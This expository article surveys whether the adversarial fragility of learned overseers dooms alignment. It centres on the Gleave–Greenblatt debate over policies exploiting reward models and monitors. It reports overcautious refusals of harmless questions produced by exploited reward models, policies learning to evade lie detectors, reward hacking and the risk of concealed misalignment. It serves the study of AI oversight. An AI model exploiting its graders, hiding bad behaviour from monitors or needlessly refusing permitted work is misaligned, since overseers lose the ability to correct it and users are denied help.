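# Do Limits on Adversarial Robustness Doom Learned Overseers Under Optimization Pressure?

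## Learned overseers and the argument that they must fail

A learned overseer is a machine learning model that scores or checks the outputs of another AI system, called the policy. The policy is a probability distribution over outputs, given an input such as a user's question. Developers rely on overseers because a language model writes far more than people can read, and because nobody has a formula for much of what developers want from it, such as tact or sound medical advice. The two main kinds of overseer are reward models and monitors. A reward model scores each output, and developers use the scores to train the policy or to pick among its outputs. A monitor flags or blocks bad outputs, usually while the policy is in use.

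Machine learning models can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013. They have since proved that some learned models must have it, or can avoid it only with much more data or a much larger model. Training a policy to get a high score from a learned overseer resembles a search for such inputs, because the policy's outputs are the overseer's inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this means learned overseers must fail.

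### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote, which gives a starting policy. They then sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They train the reward model on many such comparisons. It is usually also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x.

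The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ at 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score of y minus the score of y′. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

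In the last stage developers adjust the policy to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a constant τ times the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the starting policy's. For example, if the starting policy gives either of two answers with equal probability and the trained policy always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Training algorithms only approximate the best policy for this objective, but it has a simple exact form:

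π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If one answer scores five points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 150 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.5. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours outputs that the overseer scores highly, so a lower τ means more pressure. The factor depends only on the total score, so points that come from a reward model's mistake count as much as points for a good answer.

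Developers can repeat the loop, and how often they do so matters a good deal. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes refining the reward model with the updated policy and additional human feedback, then resuming training of the policy.

Best-of-n sampling also applies optimization pressure, without any training. It draws n outputs from a policy and keeps the one the overseer scores highest. For example, an assistant might draft sixteen replies and show the user only the top-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality eventually falls while the overseer's score keeps rising. It gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for sixteen drafts, 6 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many drafts.

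A monitor is outside this loop. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors that pass a suspicious case to a person or trigger a fail-safe, and notes that too many false alarms wear out the people who respond to them. Since a monitor's verdict is not a training signal, the policy has no direct incentive to fool it. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the monitor still faces some optimization pressure. If developers abort a training run or change its settings when the monitor flags a problem, they are selecting for runs that it doesn't flag, much as researchers overfit to a test set by consulting it too often. A policy that knows about the monitor and has long-term aims of its own might also try to fool it, though without the trial and error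 that training against a reward model provides.

### Where learned graders remain

By 2026 a good part of training no longer needs a learned reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the tests. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on rule-based rewards alone, and that the model mixed languages in its answers. For the released R1, the company went back to preference-based training in the final stages. Liu and colleagues conclude that automatic checks capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone, so they complement learned rewards but don't replace them.

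The learned graders that remain have changed form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder-to-verify tasks, it replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with a language model that judges answers using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The policy network itself does the judging, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles at once. This fits poorly with the usual picture of an attacker facing a separate defender.

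Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, study the same kind of grader in medicine, law and finance. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but a language model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about medication, and subtracts 4 for an invented dosage. An answer that advises emergency care and invents a dosage earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the model overlooks the invented dosage, the same answer earns 0.625.

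### Errors and attackers

An adversarial example is an input chosen because a learned model gets it wrong. Training can select such inputs without anyone intending it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness learned to refuse harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model that had played no part in training gave them negative ones. The refusals were adversarial examples for the first reward model, and training had taught the policies to produce them regularly.

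The error set is the set of inputs on which the overseer's verdict is wrong. It includes the yogurt refusal and every other needless refusal that the same reward model rates highly. For a monitor, "wrong" means passing a bad output or stopping a good one. A reward model gives a score rather than a verdict, so "wrong" has to be defined by convention. The errors that matter most in training are answers that score well above their true quality, because training favours them.

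A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what it knows and how many attempts it has. In a common one for image classifiers, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and can shift each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change the threat model allows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of DiffPure, a leading defence at the time, which achieved 74% accuracy on unaltered images and 43% under a perturbation of that size.

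Other attackers have more freedom but less knowledge of the system they attack. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the author of a malicious program can rewrite it completely, because it has to get past the detector but need not resemble any harmless program. The author may also be unable to see inside the detector and have to learn from its responses. A policy in training is closer to this attacker than to the one who nudges pixels, because it can produce any text and learns about the overseer through scores.

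### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic argument about learned oversight has four premises.

1. Every learned overseer has errors.
2. Theorems limit how far anyone can remove them.
3. Optimization against the overseer finds the errors that remain.
4. A policy that finds them ends up badly trained or dangerous.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) traces the errors to the training data, in which people have labeled too few examples to cover everything a policy might write, so the reward model fails systematically on novel responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible outputs a hundred tokens long, so the reward model has to score nearly all of them by generalizing from the labeled examples.

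Premise 2 draws on several families of results. Some show that, for certain distributions, a model with even a small error rate must have errors close to most ordinary inputs. Others show that robustness can require more training examples, parameters or computation. Their assumptions differ, and it is far from obvious that reward models for language satisfy them.

The basic reasoning for premise 3 is statistical. Liu and colleagues define the reward model's error as the gap between the learned score and the true quality it stands for. Picking the output with the highest score selects both for quality and for error in the output's favour, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the outputs that optimization selects. The shift in the policy makes this worse, because the policy starts to produce answers that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons,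 and a reward model that was accurate on the old answers may not be accurate on the new ones.

Premise 4 connects the argument to safety. FAR.AI worries more about how the exploit affects the policy than about the exploited overseer itself. The policy may come out of training capable and misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Three responses to the argument differ on which premises hold. FAR.AI's researchers accept all four for most current alignment schemes, though they base premise 2 more on a decade of broken defences than on theorems. In a discussion beneath *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt grants premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3 where people correct the reward model often enough. He also rejects premise 4 for the exploits that still get through, which he expects to reduce performance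 but not safety. On a third view, premises 1 to 3 hold for any agent that searches for whatever its grader will score highest, so developers should not build such agents, and premise 4 would then have nothing to apply to.

### Existence, reach and harm

The argument conflates whether overseer errors exist, whether the policy can reach them, and whether reaching them does harm. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

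Whether an overseer makes errors on some inputs depends on the overseer and the space of possible inputs, not on any policy. Most of the theorems address whether such errors exist or how close they lie to ordinary inputs. Even a proof that errors are unavoidable does not show that a particular policy will reach one.

Whether a policy finds an overseer's errors depends on where the policy starts, how hard training pushes it and what it can learn about the overseer. Suppose that one in a thousand of a policy's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model, and that such an answer outscores every honest one. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers (best-of-16) then returns an exploit about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so about 63% of the time. If only one answer in a billion exploits the flaw, best-of-1,000 returns an exploit about once in a million attempts, though the flaw would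 look equally bad to someone auditing the reward model. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n sampling because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so a series of small gains in score can lead to answers that the starting policy would practically never have given. On the other hand, the optimization pressure may come only from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step by following the local slope and does not deliberately look for flaws.

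In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a grader's errors did not translate directly into a bad policy. They trained small language models with graders of very different quality and price, then had three frontier models score the results. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive grader with openly available weights, came on average within one point in a hundred of the best grader tested and delivered 95% of the available improvement. Yet on hard medical questions, its agreement with the frontier models had an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Another grader, Qwen3 8B, had about the same F1 score on those questions, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than before training. The experiments do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that agreement measured on a fixed set of answers misses the errors a policy encounters as it changes. The three frontier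 models may also share blind spots, in which case their scores would not reveal a policy that exploited one.

The harm an error does also depends on what the overseer is for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a hypothetical reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and, through a flaw, +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs. A car trained on these rewards could well learn to exploit the flaw, but the worst result is a late passenger. This is a low-stakes failure because no single mistake does lasting harm, so developers can notice the problem and retrain. A monitor that guards against one catastrophic action works in a high-stakes setting, where a single reachable error is enough to cause disaster, however accurate the monitor is otherwise.

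## The view that exploitable overseers defeat most alignment schemes

The fullest case for pessimism is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay by Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive. Gleave argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to train or check it. His best guess is that an attacker with moderate resources can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. If the powerful system exploits the systems that train or check it, the plan fails.

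### The main system and its helpers

Gleave uses "main system" for the policy, which acts in the world, and "helpers" for the models that developers use to train or check it. Helpers include overseers, tools that search for inputs on which the main system misbehaves, and tools that inspect its internal workings. He worries less about outsiders tricking the main system, because an aligned system that people can trick is not necessarily dangerous.

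How likely the main system is to exploit a helper depends on its incentive and its ability. The incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the training signal, because exploiting the helper then earns reward. Ability depends on computing power and on knowledge of the helper, which can range from a rough idea of the tests to full access to the helper's weights. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave rates five families of schemes on both counts:

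| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A learned reward model supplies the training signal, so the main system has a high incentive to exploit it. People can correct the reward model as training goes on, but Gleave thinks the main system may find exploits faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool the people too. Greenblatt disputes how much this matters. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Such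 methods guard against outputs that fool an unaided person, but not against outputs that fool both the person and the assisting model, so the rating stays the same.

Imitation learning trains the main system to reproduce human demonstrations. Overfitting to the demonstrations is the closest equivalent to exploiting a helper, and it is fairly harmless, though a model might still develop aims of its own and hide them. Gleave rates the system's ability to exploit a helper as medium under both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the whole difference in risk comes from the incentive to do so. However, imitation levels off at around human performance.

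Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. Developers start with a model trained by imitation, which they presume to be safe, and have it break a hard question into parts and send them to copies of itself. They then train a new model to imitate the combined system, and repeat the process. The model gets better results by avoiding questions its copies are likely to get wrong, so Gleave rates its incentive to exploit them as low. Its ability to exploit them is high because they share its weaknesses, which it may be able to identify. One bad answer deep in the tree of questions could also corrupt every answer that depends on it.

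The main system is rated low on its ability to exploit auditing tools, such as a monitor that developers run once at the end of training, because it can't practise on them and may not know what they test. Its incentive to exploit them is rated medium because developers create some pressure to do so when they adjust the training after a failed check. Gleave thinks developers are more likely to make such adjustments than to scrap a very expensive system.

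Gleave calls the ratings subjective, and they are not based on measurements. They imply that incentive matters more than ability, since amplification has the highest ability rating and still comes out safer than reinforcement learning. The table has no row for training on automatic checks such as a program's tests.

### The robustness tax

The ratings assume that helpers are exploitable. Gleave knows of no learned system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack, and his examples of failures include Go programs that play far better than any human. He draws on the theorems when he considers whether the problem will go away as systems become more capable.

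1. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simplified classification problem.
2. Real image classifiers show a similar conflict. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly. Undefended classifiers had matched that four years earlier, and the best of them had since reached 91%.
3. Robustness therefore costs capability in general. Gleave calls this cost a "robustness tax", by analogy with the alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to make a system safe.
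4. The most capable systems at any given time have probably not paid the tax, so they may be the most exploitable.

The argument depends most on its third step. A theorem about a simplified problem shows that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and the measurements come from image classifiers facing small changes to pixels. Neither shows that a model that scores text must lose accuracy to become robust. The size of the loss also varies. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the DiffPure defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.43% to 94%, making errors about ten times as common. Gleave cites newer training methods that have reduced the loss. He also notes that pretraining, which makes classifiers more capable, tends to make them more robust.

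Even if robustness does reduce capability, the loss might be tolerable. Gleave suggests that developers could "overshoot", building a system more capable than they need and giving up the excess capability for robustness. An overseer seems a better candidate for this than a commercial product, because it doesn't have to be the most capable model on the market. But it may have to judge the work of the most capable model, and a four-year lag would then be a serious handicap.

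Gleave also cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that robustness to small pixel changes can conflict with robustness to changes such as rotating the image. This trade-off could be a problem for overseers, since a policy is not restricted to one kind of change.

### Broken defences

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has broken many published defences. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he explains that attacks are so easy because they use the same method as training. Developers reduce a network's errors by using gradient descent on its parameters, and an attacker can increase the error by using gradient descent on the input image. Anyone who can train a network can therefore attack it, and can test a proposed defence in the same way.

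Researchers still got the tests wrong. Carlini's example is a defence published at a top security conference, whose classifier got 92% of ordinary images right. When he ran the attack that came with the code, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists many failed defences against adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed detection methods. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven had only obscured the gradients that attackers follow. A later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports bypassing twelve recent defences for language models, most of them more than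 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Carlini cites the field's best results to answer the objection that a critic can always find weak papers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the highest robust accuracy rose steadily until 2020, on a trend that would have reached about 90% within a few years. Accuracy levelled off for the next four years instead. By his count, researchers had by then written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples.

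Carlini expects alignment researchers to have a harder time. An image has a correct label, but nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so researchers can't test defences automatically. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, likewise argues that the move to language models has made the field's situation worse. Carlini grants that text may be easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs, but he worries that nobody could tell whether a defence for text had worked. He advises researchers to avoid any problem whose solution would require solving adversarial examples first.

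This record is strong evidence that helpers will not withstand determined experts, but weaker evidence about training. The image defences faced an attacker with full access to the network and freedom to alter any pixel, which Carlini admits may have been too hard a problem to set. He studies the worst case because if a determined attacker can't make a model fail, it won't fail by chance either. But an expert's success with full access does not show that a training process, which usually receives only scores, will find the same flaw.

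### What would count as solved

Gleave defines success much more loosely than Carlini's field has. He considers adversarial robustness solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade. It would count even if they could temporarily divert most of a system's resources, provided that this did no lasting harm and that they eventually ran out of such tricks. The problem could therefore be solved by his definition even if robust accuracy on an image benchmark remained low.

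In 2023 he nevertheless gave only a 20% chance of a solution before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society. He gave a 45% chance of a solution afterwards and a 35% chance of no solution.

A solution might come early if someone has a new idea or if robustness improves along with capability. After a decade of slow progress, Gleave doubted that either would happen soon. He thought a later solution was more likely, because by then vulnerable systems would be costing people a lot of money and AI could do some of the research. He compared this with cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades before defenders gained the advantage. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, while its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears secure. There may also be no solution, if better machine learning helps attackers as much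 as defenders. Intelligence hasn't made humans immune to manipulation either, and manipulation has badly harmed some members of cults.

A solution that arrives after transformative AI comes too late for the overseers that helped train the first such systems. These figures therefore imply an 80% chance that those overseers would be exploitable. Gleave did not estimate how often the systems they trained would exploit them.

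### Working with faulty helpers

Gleave didn't expect robust helpers in time, so he recommended fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the helpers fail. The approach is modeled on computer security, where engineers fix the flaws they find but also restrict what each program can do, to limit the damage from flaws they miss. He preferred this to more work on robustness itself, which already had a large research community and had made modest progress.

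Some of his proposals limit the main system's access to its helpers. Developers can stop the main system from querying any helper that isn't needed for the training signal, and keep that helper's results out of training. They can also use several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that searches for bad behaviour and another that inspects the network's internals, in the hope that at least one detects a problem. Averaging their verdicts would be less safe, because an input that fools one model often fools others.

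When the helper supplies the training signal, isolation offers only limited protection, and Gleave proposes reducing the optimization pressure on the helper instead. Imitation gives a starting policy that has not been optimized against any overseer. Developers can then use a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling to control how much optimization they add. They already do something close to this in RLHF, so part of the proposal is to treat the penalty as a safety measure and look for better ones.

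He also suggests changing the order of training. Ordinarily, an overseer has to withstand each new exploit the first time it appears. Developers could instead periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the updated overseer. An exploit that worked once would then do no lasting damage, as long as it no longer worked on the updated overseer. If the retrained system behaved differently from the one trained with the older overseer, that difference might reveal an exploit. The method requires extra training and depends on someone noticing the exploit at some point.

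### What has changed since 2023

In July 2024, FAR.AI restated the argument in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which says that a "student" model in training can be expected, in most circumstances, to exploit the "teacher" that scores it. That October, in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave still called the balance between attack and defence "very offense dominated", although larger models had been somewhat harder to attack in his experiments.

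By September 2025 he was much more hopeful than in 2023. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a podcast interview, he argued that several weak defences can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If an attack gets past each of three layers 1% of the time, it gets past all three once in a million attempts. He compared the layers to the digits of a PIN, which protect an account only if the bank doesn't reveal which digit was wrong. He said current layers fall short of this independence because developers often build them from the same underlying model. He also thought careful engineering and scalable oversight could probably keep systems safe up to human level and a little beyond, although he warned that hasty fixes could teach models to hide bad behaviour.

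The larger change came in 2026, after FAR.AI had run about 1,500 combinations of known attacks against four leading models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack. Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers would win, but that defenders now seemed to have the advantage against people seeking detailed help with harmful projects. Such attackers have to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor, and they may lose their accounts if caught. The test did not include attackers who adapt to each refusal, and Gleave estimated that a persistent expert could still break the best systems within weeks.

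This reversal concerns misuse by outsiders and doesn't carry over easily to reward models. A policy in training can't be banned, makes an enormous number of attempts, and gets a score after each one. In Gleave's PIN analogy, each score is a hint about how close the guess was. He does not appear to have published new figures to replace the 20%, 45% and 35%.

FAR.AI's more recent experiments bear more directly on helpers in training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Gleave, used a lie detector, a simple classifier that estimates from a language model's internal activations whether a response is deceptive. They sent suspicious responses to a reliable but expensive labeler and the rest to a cheap one that lies could fool. They then trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons and used it to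 train the policy. They never used the lie detector's score as a reward, in keeping with Gleave's advice to isolate helpers.

When the detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models could have exploited the reward model better, so the trend counts against the view that oversight must weaken as policies improve. But 14% is far more than one would expect from the detector's 1% miss rate, and some of the gap may come from training that favoured the lies the detector missed.

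The detector also depended heavily on its training data. Set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets caught as many lies but flagged 3.7% to 14% of the honest Llama responses and 43% to 67% of the honest Qwen ones. At 67%, the expensive labeler would have to read most of the honest answers, so the method would save very little.

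## The view that weak robustness only makes human feedback cost more

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that policies will exploit learned reward models, but doubts that this matters much. He debated this with Gleave in 2023, first in the comments on Gleave's essay about vulnerable systems and later in the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about attacks Gleave's team had found against Go programs. Greenblatt thinks a fragile reward model makes human feedback less sample-efficient, so people must label more outputs to get the same improvement in the policy. He regards this as an ordinary engineering cost that companies already have commercial reasons to reduce.

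### How the loop repairs the reward model

The claim concerns online training, in which developers repeat the RLHF loop and people keep labeling the policy's newest outputs. As *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes it, each round ends with people comparing pairs of answers from the newly updated policy, and developers train the next round's reward model on those comparisons.

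Suppose the reward model gives three extra points to any answer that cites a source, whether or not the source exists. At τ = 1, training can make such answers about 20 times as likely relative to the rest, so invented citations soon become common in the policy's outputs. The next pairs come from the current policy, so people see these citations and prefer the answers without them. Once developers refit the reward model to these choices, the bonus disappears and further training makes invented citations less common. Training may next exploit a bonus for long answers, which the same process corrects.

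Gleave first took the argument to be that enough rounds would produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt replied that he was not claiming this. The reward model has to be right only on average, about what the current policy produces, and only until the next labels arrive, so a flaw that gives top marks to text the policy never writes does no harm. A strong enough attack could always defeat the reward model, but developers never need to optimize that hard against any one version. Each batch of labels lets them optimize a bit further.

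Gleave accepted this. In his restatement, people could in principle score every output themselves, and a reward model saves some of that labor. Developers ultimately want a good policy, so a fragile reward model doesn't matter as long as the feedback has steered the policy well.

Greenblatt also pointed out that developers can do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), then a new method, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy itself:

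r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers can fit the policy directly to people's choices. Greenblatt thought Gleave should see this as a complete solution to the robustness problem in ordinary RLHF. Gleave suspected it only hid the problem. His suspicion is reasonable, since DPO comes from the same objective and the policy contains an implicit reward model that can generalize just as badly. DPO also hasn't made separate reward models obsolete. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that the methods they tried without one were not competitive.

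### How fast the cost grows

Gleave's main reply was that "less sample-efficient" could mean almost anything. The number of labels needed might grow linearly or exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. For example, 20 independent features of an answer, such as its length or its use of citations, might each mislead a reward model. People would need about 20 corrections if one correction per feature generalized to every answer with that feature, but about a million if they had to correct each combination of features separately. With 30 features, the figures would be about 30 and a billion. Gleave remarked that in the exponential case developers might as well drop the reward model and have people train the policy directly.

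Gleave had some reason to fear the bad case. In adversarial training, developers deliberately train a model on attacks against it, which makes the model harder to attack but still leaves it vulnerable. He saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF should work better. His team's later work on Go followed the same pattern. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, which stopped the known attacks but failed against new kinds. However, a Go program has to withstand an attacker that keeps training against it after the defender has finished, while Greenblatt's reward model has to last only until the next batch of labels.

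Greenblatt's answer was mostly empirical. RLHF was commercially popular, labels did not seem to be a serious bottleneck, and larger models appeared to need fewer of them, though he said his understanding of that trend was limited. He thought Gleave's view implied that RLHF either was already too expensive to compete with cheaper, less safe reward signals or would become so as models grew more powerful, which would reverse the trend. He saw little sign that RLHF was already too expensive and no particular reason to expect that it would become so. If the cost of labels did become a problem, he would work directly on sample efficiency rather than on adversarial robustness.

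Gleave objected that the same reasoning would also suggest that nobody needs to worry about AI safety, since models had become better behaved as they grew. He added that he found that conclusion fairly plausible, and that an improved RLHF might well be enough. Greenblatt replied that extrapolating a trend is fine unless there is a specific reason to expect it to stop. He thought there was a clear reason in the case of AI takeover, and asked Gleave to name one for label costs.

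When the two resumed the argument in the comments on the Go post, Gleave questioned whether sample efficiency was good even then. He did not consider any existing model aligned, and he expected that GPT-4 and Claude would be much better aligned if developers had practically unlimited high-quality feedback. The cost might also vary greatly between tasks. RLHF is hard to get working, so outsiders mostly see the tasks where it succeeded. Where it fails, companies will have strong economic reasons to build the system anyway, using a less reliable measure of success.

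Label costs have since fallen, as Greenblatt expected. Asghari and colleagues matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 by continually updating the reward model and the policy, and by requesting labels for the pairs of responses where the reward model's predictions were least certain. But the labels came from a language model instead of people, and a tenfold saving on one mix of tasks doesn't show how label costs grow as tasks get harder.

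### Whether corrections arrive in time

Gleave described two ways a shortage of labels could turn into a safety problem. In the first, the pretrained model is already misaligned. A little reinforcement learning won't change its aims. Much more of it, perhaps a tenth as many steps as pretraining took, might change them if the reward signal is accurate. But developers can't train that long without the policy exploiting the reward model, so they never try.

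He found the other case more compelling. In it, the pretrained model is harmless, but developers want it to greatly outperform people. Pretraining has taught it only what the best human authors could do, so reinforcement learning has to teach new abilities instead of drawing out existing ones, which takes many more steps. Collecting new human labels for all those steps would be too expensive, so developers rely on the reward model, and the policy exploits it.

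Greenblatt asked whether Gleave was assuming that nobody collects labels during training. If so, Greenblatt agreed that the situation was probably hopeless without very strong regularization, such as a heavy KL penalty, but he said that developers already collected labels during training to avoid this problem. Gleave expected them to continue, but not quickly enough or in large enough volumes, because collecting labels is a nuisance and people do as little of it as they can. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) offers some support for Gleave's pessimism. It describes most existing implementations of RLHF as offline, meaning that developers collect preference data once and never refresh it. However, its examples come from published research, and the largest companies may work differently.

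The objection about speed is weaker than it appears, because developers can pause training while people catch up on the labels. If exploits appear every 200 steps, developers can stop every 100 and wait. That takes time and money, so the question is again how fast the cost grows. Speed is a separate problem only if people fail to notice that they should stop. Greenblatt thought they would notice, because exploiting a reward model doesn't take a very capable policy. The problem should therefore show up early, as a product that works badly, and companies would have a strong incentive to fix it.

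### What an exploit teaches the policy

When Greenblatt asked Gleave which harm he had in mind, Gleave described one that the number of human labels doesn't measure. He pictures training as a path through the space of possible programs. If the path starts at a harmless program and training rewards only good behaviour, the policy can plausibly become more capable and stay aligned. But if training rewards bad behaviour even for a while, it may strengthen some part of the policy that works against the developers. The developers may later discover the bad behaviour and penalize it, but Gleave was unsure whether the penalty would remove that part or teach it to fool the training process better.

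Greenblatt did not see why it would do the latter. He expected that a policy which had exploited a series of different flaws would generalize much like any other, and that the main result would be "somewhat lower production". On his view, a policy that invented citations and later stopped, as in the example above, would be no worse than one that had never invented them.

Neither of them cited experiments on this point. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) has since tested a related case, in which developers use an imperfect lie detector while preparing the training data. Depending on the conditions, the resulting policy became honest or learned to evade the detector. The paper also identifies a drawback of greater sample efficiency, the trend Greenblatt favours. A more sample-efficient reward model needs fewer examples to learn that undetected lies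 earn a high score, so it can spread people's mistakes as well as their corrections. Damage from an exploit may also last longer than the exploit. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found overoptimization difficult to reverse, although they measured output quality, not concealment.

Greenblatt has become more worried about bad rewards. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he attributed much of the misbehaviour of current models to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, caused by the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He thought that leaving this problem unsolved would ultimately be catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding the wrong outputs only lowers performance. It fits better with the rest of his 2023 position, which assumed that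 people could recognize bad outputs.

### Outputs that people cannot judge

Gleave thought this assumption might be the most interesting point of disagreement. In ordinary RLHF, an answer that fools the reward model doesn't fool the person who reads it, so training on that person's label corrects the model. This fails when people can't judge the output without an assisting model, because outputs that exploit the assistant then go uncorrected. Greenblatt had said only that a similar argument would apply to debate and other such schemes.

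Gleave then tried to construct the missing argument himself. Scalable oversight already has to handle people who answer "I don't know" to many questions. A model that imitated them might also answer "I don't know" when given an adversarial example, and the oversight procedure could then try to resolve those cases. The model would have to detect adversarial examples, which Gleave considered a hard and unsolved problem, though plausibly easier than making the model robust to them.

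Buck Shlegeris gave another answer in 2024, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt works, and developed many of the ideas in conversation with him. He argues that people could understand most actions of early transformative AI systems if they spent long enough on each, and that the difficulty is the expense. For example, when an AI agent submits a change to a large program, a reviewer who studies the code, the tests and the record of the agent's work can eventually tell whether the change introduces a security hole. But reviewing every change this way would cost too much.

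On this account, developers should consider buying far fewer labels and spending far more on each. With $100,000, they could buy 100,000 quick judgments at $1 each or 500 careful reviews at $200 each. Whether 500 reviews are enough depends on the model's sample efficiency, so Shlegeris considers it extremely important to find out how sample efficiency changes with model size. He also considers delay separately from the number of labels, because a careful review that arrives late is less useful for online training.

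This answers Gleave for outputs that are expensive to judge, but not for outputs that people would misjudge at any affordable price. Shlegeris acknowledges that sufficiently subtle actions would exhaust a project's budget. His argument depends on much of the risk coming from systems not far above human level, as he expects.
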